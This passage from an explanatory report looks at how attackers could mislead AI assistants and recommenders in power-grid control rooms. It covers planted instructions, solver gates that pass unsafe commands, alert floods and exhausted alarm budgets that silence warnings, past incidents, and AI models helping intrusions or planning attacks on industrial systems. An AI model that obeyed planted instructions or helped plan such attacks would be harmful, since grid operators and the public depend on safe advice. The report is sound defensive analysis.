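**Read-only access** prevents an assistant from operating equipment, so it cannot open a line even if a planted note contains an instruction to do so. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the control layer, Mistral-Nemo carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval. Yet the assistant in the outage example needed only permission to read tickets. With read-only access, an attacker can cause harm only through bad advice, and the outcome depends on the human who receives it.

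**Calculation by a power-flow solver.** Language models can make up or miscalculate numbers, so the Greek prototype takes every figure from a conventional program and inserts it into the answer. Without the control layer, only 39 per cent of Mistral-Nemo's answers had data to support every figure. With it, all of them did. The model can still request the wrong calculation. In 11 of 310 runs it chose the wrong data, date, hour or number of records, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand, so the answer contained real figures that didn't match the question.

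A solver can also act as a gate that checks a proposed action before it is released. Rafy tested such a gate on a 14-bus grid, using a random generator of mostly unsafe commands in place of a language model. The gate blocked all 421 unsafe commands in the simulated attacks. This result was almost certain because the gate and the scoring used the same grid model. When the true line limits were 20 per cent lower than those in the gate's model, the gate accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe commands.

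A solver-based gate, like the operators' own simulations, offers little protection if it starts from the same false state estimate as the assistant. Xia's gate, which included a residual test, approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests under these conditions.

Xia's alternative gate also reads four customer meters that the attacker cannot alter, then adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading. It approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests but also rejected 22 per cent of safe ones, all of them very close to the voltage limit. Attacks designed against it raised the share of unsafe requests it approved to 20 per cent. Haiku and Sonnet used this gate in at least 93 per cent of runs when Xia offered it as an optional tool, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly accepted, mostly because of wrong phase records.

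**Source links.** Each answer from the Greek prototype includes the tool and settings that produced its figures, so an operator can spot a wrong date or data series. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators notice such errors. Links are less useful against omissions, because a summary that leaves out a ticket has no link to it. In the outage example, a better safeguard would be for ordinary software to list every retrieved ticket beside the summary, so the planner could see that the summary left out the ticket for line 2–3.

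After an incident, investigators would need a record of what the AI system read, what it did and why. Without one, they would struggle to tell a planted instruction from an ordinary model error. Most utilities could not reconstruct this information, according to an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026).

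## How can floods of alerts and requests overload operators, and what limits them?

Human approval protects the grid only if operators have time to judge what they approve. An attacker who cannot get a harmful action past an attentive operator can try to trigger so many alarms, warnings and requests that the operator answers some hastily or not at all.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, compare alert floods to the floods of traffic that make a website unreachable. Their attacker hides a real attack among many feints, which are harmless actions meant only to trigger alerts. The idea is older than AI in control rooms. According to *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), the FBI warned in March 2001 of a program called Stick, which automated such floods against software that watches computer networks for intruders.

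### How one false reading becomes many requests

Suppose an attacker makes line 1–3 in the three-bus network appear to carry 90 MW, above its limit of 85 MW. The SCADA system raises an overload alarm. Contingency analysis may add an alarm for each single failure that would push the line further over its limit. The recommender proposes redispatch, adds a warning if its confidence is low, and waits for approval. If the operator rejects the proposal and the false reading persists, the recommender may propose something similar five minutes later.

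Small errors in the reported data can be enough to cause repeated alarms. If a line's reported flow alternates between 84 and 86 MW at successive five-minute steps, it rises above the line's limit six times an hour and can trigger six new alarms. Engineers call this a chattering alarm, and faulty equipment causes it too.

An attacker who wants to flood operators with alerts does not need a stealthy attack, because readings that fail the residual test also produce alerts. False alarms from attack detectors add to the flood. Some assistants are another source of alerts. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the two power-grid uses planned for AINETUS includes alerting the operator when data limitations prevent the assistant from acting fully on its own. This is sensible, but it lets an attacker create extra work for operators just by making the data worse.

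An attacker adds to a load of ordinary alarms that may be a bigger problem for operators than the recommender's own proposals. In the 14-bus tests by Tjhay and colleagues, the learned attacker changed about 15 recommendations a day and the strongest random faults changed about 10. One operator could judge that many, although a larger grid might produce more. Ordinary alarms arrive much faster. *Building smarter grids with AI*, a presentation on EU projects, reports that the distribution company E-REDES gets up to 200 alarm messages a minute and that only about 10 per cent of its 8.6 million historical records are relevant.

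The same false data causes more alarms at peak demand, because more lines are close to their limits and a small error is enough to make them appear overloaded. The operator is also busier with real problems then.

### Why two more requests can triple the delay

A simple queue shows how much the existing workload matters. Suppose one operator can judge an average of 15 requests an hour, or one every four minutes. In the standard model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

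W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the operator can judge in an hour and λ the number that arrive. At 12 requests an hour, W is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. Two more requests an hour raise it to 60 minutes, because they cut the operator's spare capacity from three requests an hour to one. At 6 requests an hour, two more raise it only from 6.7 to 8.6 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number of open requests | Still undecided after 15 minutes |
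|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 6.7 min | 0.7 | 11% |
| 8 | 53% | 8.6 min | 1.1 | 17% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 min | 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 min | 14 | 78% |

The last column matters because an overloaded line may soon disconnect. *Learning to run a power network with trust* gives 15 minutes as an example in its simulator. If 15 or more requests arrive each hour, the model has no stable average. At 20 an hour, the backlog grows by about five requests an hour.

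Requests that are harder to judge can delay operators, just as additional requests do. At 12 requests an hour, the mean delay also reaches 60 minutes if each judgement takes an average of 37 seconds longer. An attacker could therefore slow operators down with a few ambiguous cases, without sending what looks like a flood.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, and that the time needed to judge each one follows an exponential distribution, which varies widely around its mean. One operator handles the requests in order of arrival, never abandons one, and works at the same speed however long the queue is. Real alarms come in bursts after a disturbance, which makes delays worse. Operators also skip requests, reorder them and rush. Under pressure they might keep the queue short by judging badly, which would count as success in the model.

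The results are also long-run averages. At 14 requests an hour, the queue would take a day or more to build up to its 60-minute average, so a burst lasting one hour would do less damage than the table suggests.

### What rate can an operator handle?

The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in the process industries, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out their targets for each operator console:

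| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 per 10 minutes | About 1 per 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Alarms left active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Mix of low, medium and high priority | About 80, 15 and 5% | About 80, 15 and 5% |

Guides sometimes differ on the details. The equipment maker ABB gives the EEMUA figure for the first ten minutes after a major upset as under 10 alarms. These figures come from summaries of earlier editions of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, which reached its fourth edition in 2024.

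An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. ISA-18.2 allows alarm floods for less than 1 per cent of the time, or about seven hours a month.

The target of one alarm every ten minutes equals 6 an hour, the lower rate in the queue example. The higher rate is 12 an hour, which both documents treat as the most an operator can manage as a long-term average, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* recommends corrective action above 18 an hour.

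These benchmarks rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. The Centre also assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the effect. The four minutes in the queue example cover only the decision, so the example is fairly optimistic about how quickly an operator can handle each alarm.

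Many plants miss the targets even when they are not under attack. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) found that only about a third of 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants met the EEMUA rate in normal operation.

The 1998 explosions at an Australian gas plant, which killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks, show what can happen when alarms become routine. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, says operators had routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The everyday rate is 13 to 17 an hour, only slightly above the supposed maximum. An attacker may not need a large flood if operators have already learned to ignore the screen after months of nuisance alarms. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, says that when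 few alarms in a control room lead to any action, operators come to use them for general monitoring and may pay less attention to them.

### What experiments with people have found

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, ran one of the larger control-room experiments on alarm floods. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. The first of four groups had a basic alarm system, and the second had one that prioritised critical alarms. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus an AI decision-support system.

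Each participant faced two faults with few alarms and one with a flood. In the flood scenario, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. Significantly fewer participants with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm than those with the basic system (p = 0.034). The two quieter scenarios showed no such difference. The simulator logged similar numbers of alarms in both groups during the flood, so the benefit probably came from how the system presented them.

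The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would normally fall below p = 0.05 by chance. They also report that the group with prioritised alarms adjusted the cooling less accurately and responded more slowly. The finding about speed is misleading, because in this scenario the paper defines "response time" as how long the operator kept the temperature from spiking, so a longer time is better.

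AI advice can reduce operators' workload when it is correct. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people working in the same kind of simulated plant with and without AI recommendations. Those with the recommendations reported a lower workload and were more aware of the situation. The paper also cites an experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and decided 25 per cent faster when they used a support system for abnormal events in nuclear plants. Neither experiment tested advice based on data that an attacker had falsified.

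The closest test of deliberately false alarms took place in a hospital. Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, put 20 intensive care nurses on a simulated ward, each with three patients played by actors. The researchers made one monitor after another show dangerously low blood pressure, about 90 seconds apart. Then all six monitors on the ward sounded alarms at once. The patients said throughout that they felt fine.

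Twelve of the 20 nurses realised that the monitors were wrong. Of the other eight, four became uncertain and frustrated and stopped acting, and four gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient. Eleven of the 20 had worked for more than ten years, so experience alone did not make the test easy. The nurses who recognised the attack talked more to the patients and to a colleague, and made more use of equipment that did not depend on the network. An operator at a control centre would need a similar independent source, such as a separate meter or a call to a substation.

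No nurse rejected the readings while the alarms concerned one patient at a time. All 12 rejected them in the last phase, when the simultaneous alarms became implausible and a colleague working with the researchers gave hints. A grid attacker might likewise have more success with a few believable alarms than with hundreds.

Overreliance on AI can be just as dangerous when the AI raises no alerts. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, warn in joint guidance that people who depend too much on AI may overlook safety information that the AI has missed.

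### Has anyone tested a deliberate flood through a recommender?

No published experiment appears to have flooded human operators through a grid recommender. The AI4REALNET project has the components for such an experiment. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists the robustness study by Tjhay and colleagues, which had no human participants, and a separate user-experience evaluation of a congestion tool. According to CORDIS, the project's test plan also includes protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. A combined test would run a perturbation agent while real operators use the assistant, and count the genuine problems they miss.

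Huang and Zhu studied deliberate floods using simulated operators. In their first model, an operator who notices a new alert stops inspecting the previous one, and an operator with too little time is more likely to decide wrongly. They found that the risk rises with the number of alerts multiplied by the time each one needs. Workload in the queue model depends on the same product.

Their remedy is to make some alerts less noticeable so that the operator can finish inspecting the others. Suppose 30 alerts an hour arrive at random and each needs four uninterrupted minutes. If the operator turns to every new alert, only about 4.1 an hour get the full four minutes. Highlighting every second alert raises that number to 6.1, and highlighting every third raises it to 6.8. Highlighting every fourth gives only 6.4, because the operator then spends more time than necessary on each. The method helps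 only when the load is heavy. At 12 alerts an hour, highlighting every second one would slightly reduce the number of complete inspections.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, developed a system that learns which categories of alert to play down for a particular operator. In simulations, it reduced the risk from alert floods by up to 20 per cent. They also found that the most destructive floods could cost the attacker more than they were worth. But the operator may not inspect a real attack if its alert falls in a category that the system plays down, and an attacker who learns those categories could hide attacks in them.

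### Which countermeasures help?

Grouping turns many alarms with one cause into one item. If false readings at a single substation set off alarms on three lines, the operator could see one message that names the substation and lists the lines. At 14 alarms an hour, combining them into 8 groups would cut the mean delay from 60 to 8.6 minutes, provided a group takes no longer to judge than a single alarm. But the operator could miss a genuine overload if its alarm is added to a group they have already dismissed. The system should therefore show the group again when a new alarm doesn't fit the presumed cause.

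Prioritising changes the order in which the operator handles requests. Suppose 2 of 14 hourly requests are urgent and the operator always takes those next, after finishing the one in hand. In the queue model, urgent requests then take 8.3 minutes on average and the others take 69. This is a large gain for the urgent requests, and it agrees with the benefit Amazu and colleagues found, but it disappears if false data can make all 14 look urgent. Huang and Zhu consider tiered priorities insufficient against an attacker who designs the feints for a particular control room. A priority should not depend only on readings that an attacker could falsify.

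Suppressing repeated alarms is the easiest step. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants to start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often, because fixing them takes little effort. Small delays, or a margin between the levels at which an alarm starts and stops, would prevent repeated alarms from the line that alternates between 84 and 86 MW. Operators can also temporarily hide, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm. An attacker could exploit this by triggering a false alarm until the operator shelves it, so that the alarm stays hidden during a real overload on the same line. To prevent that, the system could cancel the shelving if the flow rises well above its level when the alarm was shelved, or if an independent meter confirms the overload.

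Extra staff help most when requests peak. In the model, if two operators share a single queue of 14 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision falls from 60 to 5.1 minutes, but at 6 requests an hour a second operator helps little. This assumes that both can judge every request and lose no time coordinating. Huang and Zhu point out that a larger team costs money and needs coordination, and that training people to cope with overload takes a long time and may not work. A control room could at least put a second qualified person on call for hours when the grid is heavily loaded.

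Interfaces that present tasks instead of alarms are meant to shorten each judgement. Marot and colleagues argue that traditional supervision cannot grow any further as the grid becomes more complex. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a "hypervision" interface, which gathers information from several applications and shows the operator what needs doing. If this cut the average judgement from four minutes to three, the mean delay at 14 requests an hour would fall from 60 to 10 minutes. Nobody has shown that it saves that much time on a real grid. Presenting false data as a prepared task could also make it more convincing, so the operator should be able to see the measurements behind each task and whether any disagree.

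A rate limit caps the number of requests the recommender may send, which guarantees the operator some time for each one. Someone still has to decide what happens to requests above the limit. The best-documented limit for a grid recommender left this decision to the agent.

### The attention budget

*Learning to run a power network with trust* describes the 2021 L2RPN competition, which attracted 100 participants. Their agents had to manage part of the 118-bus test grid through 24 simulated weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours. An agent could also send an alarm when it predicted that it would fail, and with each alarm it had to identify which of three areas the problem was in.

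Each alarm used up part of an attention budget, b, which stood for the operator's willingness to respond. At every five-minute step, the budget changed as follows:

- if the agent raised an alarm, b fell by 1;
- if it did not, b rose by 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3.

There are 288 five-minute steps in a day, so the budget recovered by 1.5 a day. An agent needed at least 1 left in its budget to raise an alarm. With a full budget, it could send three alarms in a row and then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

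An alarm counted as relevant if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. A later alarm would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not be specific enough. The score for a relevant alarm was

100 × [1 − ((35 − d)/25)²] × F

where d is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit only the squared version. An alarm 45 minutes ahead would earn 84 points with the right area and 56 with the wrong one. Avoiding failure altogether earned 100, and failing without a relevant alarm cost 200. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the final result and the cost of running the grid the other 70.

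| Agent | Final score | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks when each agent failed, the winner gave a relevant alarm five times and the runner-up four. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area. In six of the seven failures without a relevant alarm, the alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, often after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

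The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up, and had less than 1 left in its budget 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. It looked up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none, whereas the runner-up tended to react to each overload as it appeared.

The organisers also tested simple alarm rules on 24 scenarios. The first rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a successful warning in 14 scenarios when the agent took no other action, but in only 10 when the agent could solve some problems itself, because alarms about those problems wasted the alarm budget. A second rule also simulated the loss of further lines, which raised the number of successful warnings to 21 and 13.

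The competition shows that developers can train or design agents to use alarms sparingly, but no human received the alarms, so it does not show how human attention works. The organisers chose the figures of 3, 1 and 1.5, and a real operator's attention would not recover at a fixed rate through a night shift.

### How a budget can silence a real warning

Suppose an agent starts the morning with a full budget, and false readings lead it to raise alarms at 08:00, 08:30 and 09:00, leaving about 0.05 of the budget. The agent cannot raise another alarm until around midnight, so it cannot warn the operator if a real emergency develops during the evening peak. The attacker could then keep the agent almost silent by triggering one more false alarm every 16 hours. This rate is far below any definition of an alarm flood, and the operator might notice only that the recommender is occasionally wrong.

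The runner-up in the competition used up its alarm budget by accident. In one simulated week in January, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The opponent never falsified data, so none of the agents had to protect their budget from deliberate waste.

A lack of alarms is especially dangerous because an operator may assume that nothing is wrong, as happened in the North American blackout of 2003 after alarm software failed unnoticed. A safer design would show the operator every warning and use the budget only to decide how each one appears. A warning would interrupt the operator if there were enough budget, and otherwise appear in a ranked list, grouped with related warnings.

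The system should also tell the operator when the budget is running low, and call in a second person if the budget runs out. Three alarms in an hour that lead to no action are a reason to check the data. If the check shows that the readings were false, the system could restore the part of the budget they used.

Some warnings should not draw on the shared budget. A separate channel could carry overload alarms that come directly from protection equipment, along with recommender warnings that an independent measurement confirms. If severity alone gave access to this channel, an attacker could flood it by reporting larger false overloads. Requiring independent confirmation makes that harder, but a warning about a real emergency without a second measurement would then have to compete with other warnings for the shared budget. Separate budgets for each area would limit this problem, because false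 readings in one part of the grid could no longer use up the budget for the rest.

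## What has happened on real infrastructure?

Attackers have put false readings on operators' screens, disabled alarms and flooded a utility's telephone lines. In 2003, software failures gave control rooms a wrong picture of the grid with no attacker involved. These cases cover parts of the threat, but none of the incident reports discussed here describes a stealthy attack on grid state estimation or false data aimed at an AI recommender.

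### False readings on operators' screens

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software designed to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at the Natanz nuclear site in Iran. The early version raised the pressure in the centrifuges by closing valves so that gas could enter but not leave. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the software first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them in a loop throughout the attack. The loop fed both the control-room screens and any software that might have raised an alarm. Symantec, a security company that also analysed the code, found that Stuxnet would have stopped operators from changing the valves during an attack.

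A later version, which an antivirus company discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It suspended the normal control program, so the stored speed values stopped changing, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the normal speed from before the attack. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, but Langner found that it did not.

Stuxnet's design is well established, but its effect is still uncertain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) calls Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, because normal breakage of up to 10 per cent a year would not account for so many failures within a few months. But the paper could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the later version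 targeted. None of these analyses includes an account from the operators of what they saw or did.

A replay could also pass the residual test on a grid, because recorded readings come from a real state and agree with one another. The replay would be harder to sustain, because flows change throughout the day and live readings from meters left out of the replay would soon disagree with the recorded ones.

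Stuxnet also differs from an attack on a recommender because it operated the valves itself and needed false readings only to hide the damage, not to produce harmful advice.

The closest case from 2026 appears in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning that the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies published in April and updated in July. Since at least March, a group linked to Iran had disrupted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery, at American organisations in energy, water and local government. The attackers manipulated the data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses.

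The agencies do not say what the false displays showed, how operators responded or whether any of this happened in a grid control room. If the attackers altered only a display, a recommender with its own connection to the sensors would still receive true values, and the operator might reject good advice because it did not match the screen.

### Failed alarms and missing data

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 left 50 million people without power. It was an accident, and IT World Canada reported that investigators had found no evidence of sabotage. Two separate failures had left operators without a reliable picture of the grid. Inaccurate input data made the state estimator at the Midwest's regional grid operator ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04, according to *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, an EZ-pdh course based on the official investigation. The alarm software at FirstEnergy,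 a utility in Ohio, stopped working.

FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American grid reliability organisation, found that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system. By then it was after 15:44, too late to prevent the line failures that the course dates to between 15:05 and 15:41. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* says the operators took no action because they did not know that three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees. Investigators later concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

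A stealthy attack leaves the estimator working but makes its results wrong, which is not how the estimator failed here. The alarm failure is a closer parallel, because the lack of alarms looked the same as a quiet afternoon. A recommender that relied on the same alarm software could also have given no warning. NERC adds that if FirstEnergy's operators had recognised the failure, they could have warned the regional operator and their neighbours to watch the area more closely.

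Grid operators also lost data when attackers struck Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes damage to remote terminal units and other equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The local grid operators could no longer communicate with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska says the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped generating. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers.

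The attackers did more damage at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, so the company first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. Staff reset the controllers and loaded backups while the attackers were still in the network. This kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

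Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group.

CERT Polska does not report any false readings, but missing data would make them easier to hide. The three-bus network with flow meters alone has only one spare reading. If the meter on line 2–3 stops reporting, the other two readings will always fit some possible state, so J is always zero. An attacker could then change the reading on line 1–3 from 90 to 80 MW without raising an alarm, although the residual test catches the same change when all three meters work.

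Other attacks in 2026 took control away from operators. CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were locking American water utilities out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The agency counted more than 100 targeted water systems that month but no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. In Britain, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had caused a power plant to shut down for four days. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, so it is unclear whether the attack involved false data.

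### Flooded telephone lines in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move and open circuit breakers. The screens accurately showed what was happening, but the operators had little time to respond. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, concludes that the attackers caused the outages by using the control systems directly.

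The attackers also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre and disabled it for three hours, so customers could not report outages. They damaged the equipment that operators needed to control breakers remotely, and set the backup power for key data centres and telephone systems to switch off. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power within about six hours. More than two months later, they still could not operate the breakers remotely. Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services, but SANS and E-ISAC did not address who was responsible.

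The calls blocked the lines of a customer call centre, cutting off a source of information that did not depend on SCADA. They differed from an alert flood through a recommender because they did not reach the operators controlling the grid or require difficult judgements. A call to a substation could reveal the true state of the grid, so an attacker who falsified a recommender's data would have a similar reason to block telephone lines.

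### Has anyone attacked state estimation or a recommender?

The incidents contain several parts of such an attack, but never all of them together:

| Incident | False values | Lost data, alarms or control | Flood | Harmful action chosen because of false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout of 2003 (accident) | Bad input to the state estimator | Alarms and a usable state estimate | No | None reported; operators failed to act |
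| Stuxnet, early version | Replayed sensor values | Control of valves | No | None reported |
| Ukraine, 2015 | None reported | Remote control and customer reports | Telephone calls | None reported |
| Poland, 2025 | None reported | Contact with wind and solar farms; plant controllers | None reported | None reported |
| US controllers, 2026 | Altered displays | Alarm and shutdown functions | None reported | None reported |

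The last column describes the central step in an attack on a recommender, and it is the only column with no example among these incidents. *SoK* describes a grid assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action, but the scenario is invented.

A successful stealthy attack might never become public. Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a shared malware database in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner thinks it might have remained unknown if the later, more conspicuous version had not led researchers to it. In Poland, the plant's staff mistook sabotage for a contractor's error even though a turbine had stopped. A false reading that made redispatch slightly more expensive would give staff much less reason to investigate.

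A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. If each attack independently has a probability p of becoming public, the probability that k attacks all stay hidden is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, five attacks would all stay hidden 59 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 60 per cent, that falls to 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it is surely higher for attacks that cause blackouts, because authorities investigate large outages closely. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that stealthy attacks have not caused major blackouts, but weak evidence that they have not raised costs or caused small disruptions.

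It is also weak evidence of how well recommenders would withstand an attack. Few control rooms use them, so attackers have had few opportunities. Attackers with enough access to falsify many readings may also have easier ways to cause harm, as the Ukrainian case shows. Even conventional cyberattacks with physical effects are uncommon. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

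### Is AI making attacks on utilities easier?

Damaging an industrial plant usually takes knowledge of its equipment and processes as well as access to its computers. Most attackers have lacked the years needed to acquire that knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). AI models can now supply some of it.

Help Net Security describes an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, during a campaign from December 2025 to February 2026. The attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. They were looking for data to steal until they learned that the network had a link to industrial equipment, which Claude identified as valuable. They then tried to get into the industrial side. The case suggests that AI can help an attacker without specialist knowledge recognise an industrial target, but it is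 not evidence that AI can supply everything needed for physical damage.

In August 2026, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States, in sectors including electricity generation and distribution. The agencies described reconnaissance and the development of attack capabilities, but no confirmed outage. Experts told Sabin that AI has reduced the time and expertise attackers need to break into such systems, but has not fundamentally changed how they do it.

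Tests of AI models point the same way. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported in October on research by the security company Frenos, which gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. In 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan, success rates varied widely:

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
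| Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models | 17.9 to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best American model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

The models planned attacks but did not carry them out on a working plant, so a 90 per cent success rate does not mean nine in ten real attacks would succeed. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, though, and expects better tools to improve the results. Frenos sells security products for industrial systems. It also did not name the models, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the comparison.

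*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 got in two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps on a company network and one with 7 steps on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power used during an attempt added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker could get further with the same model by spending more on computing.

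These findings concern attacks on industrial systems in general and do not measure how much AI helps with a stealthy attack on state estimation. AI could reduce the expertise needed to calculate matching false readings, but the attacker would still need access to enough measurements.

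## How well can false data be detected before it is used?

The residual test misses any attack whose false readings agree with one another. To catch such an attack, a control room needs something the attacker cannot imitate, such as a meter beyond their reach, a recent change to the grid that they do not know about, or a detailed record of how the grid normally behaves. All of these have exposed stealthy attacks in simulation. In a real control room, they would also have to avoid overwhelming operators with false alarms.

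### Meters that an attacker cannot alter

Authentication lets the control centre detect readings that attackers have changed on the way there. A device at the substation uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and sends both together. The control centre repeats the calculation, and the codes will not match if anyone has altered the message.

A valid authentication code shows where a reading came from but not whether it is true, so an attacker who controls the device can attach a valid code to a false reading. Authentication also does not help against attacks on the control centre's database after state estimation, which Zaboli and Hong describe. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) write in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that tamper-proof and encrypted equipment requires a large investment.

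An operator can detect attacks of the form Hc without protecting every meter. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) show in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of "basic" measurements is both necessary and sufficient. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine every unknown voltage angle. To hide a false state, an attacker would have to change at least one of those readings, which the protection prevents. Bi and Zhang (2013) point out in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* that the set needs as many meters as there are unknown angles, which can mean several hundred on a large grid. On the 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, it would be 299.

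The three-bus network has two unknown angles, so protecting two well-chosen flow meters is enough to prevent stealthy attacks. If the operator can protect only one, choosing the meter on line 1–3 fixes the angle at bus 3, so a stealthy attack can no longer change the estimated flow on that line. Protecting the meter on line 2–3 instead fixes neither angle and would not stop the earlier attack, which left that meter's reading unchanged.

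Bi and Zhang developed a way to find the fewest meters that protect a chosen group of buses, such as those next to heavily loaded lines. The operator can then extend the protection in stages. On a 300-bus grid, their approximate method took seconds on a problem that might take days to solve exactly. They warn that an operator who protects meters in random order may leave many buses exposed for most of a long installation project. For a grid recommender, the lines most often close to their limits are a sensible place to start, since false readings there are most likely to change its advice.

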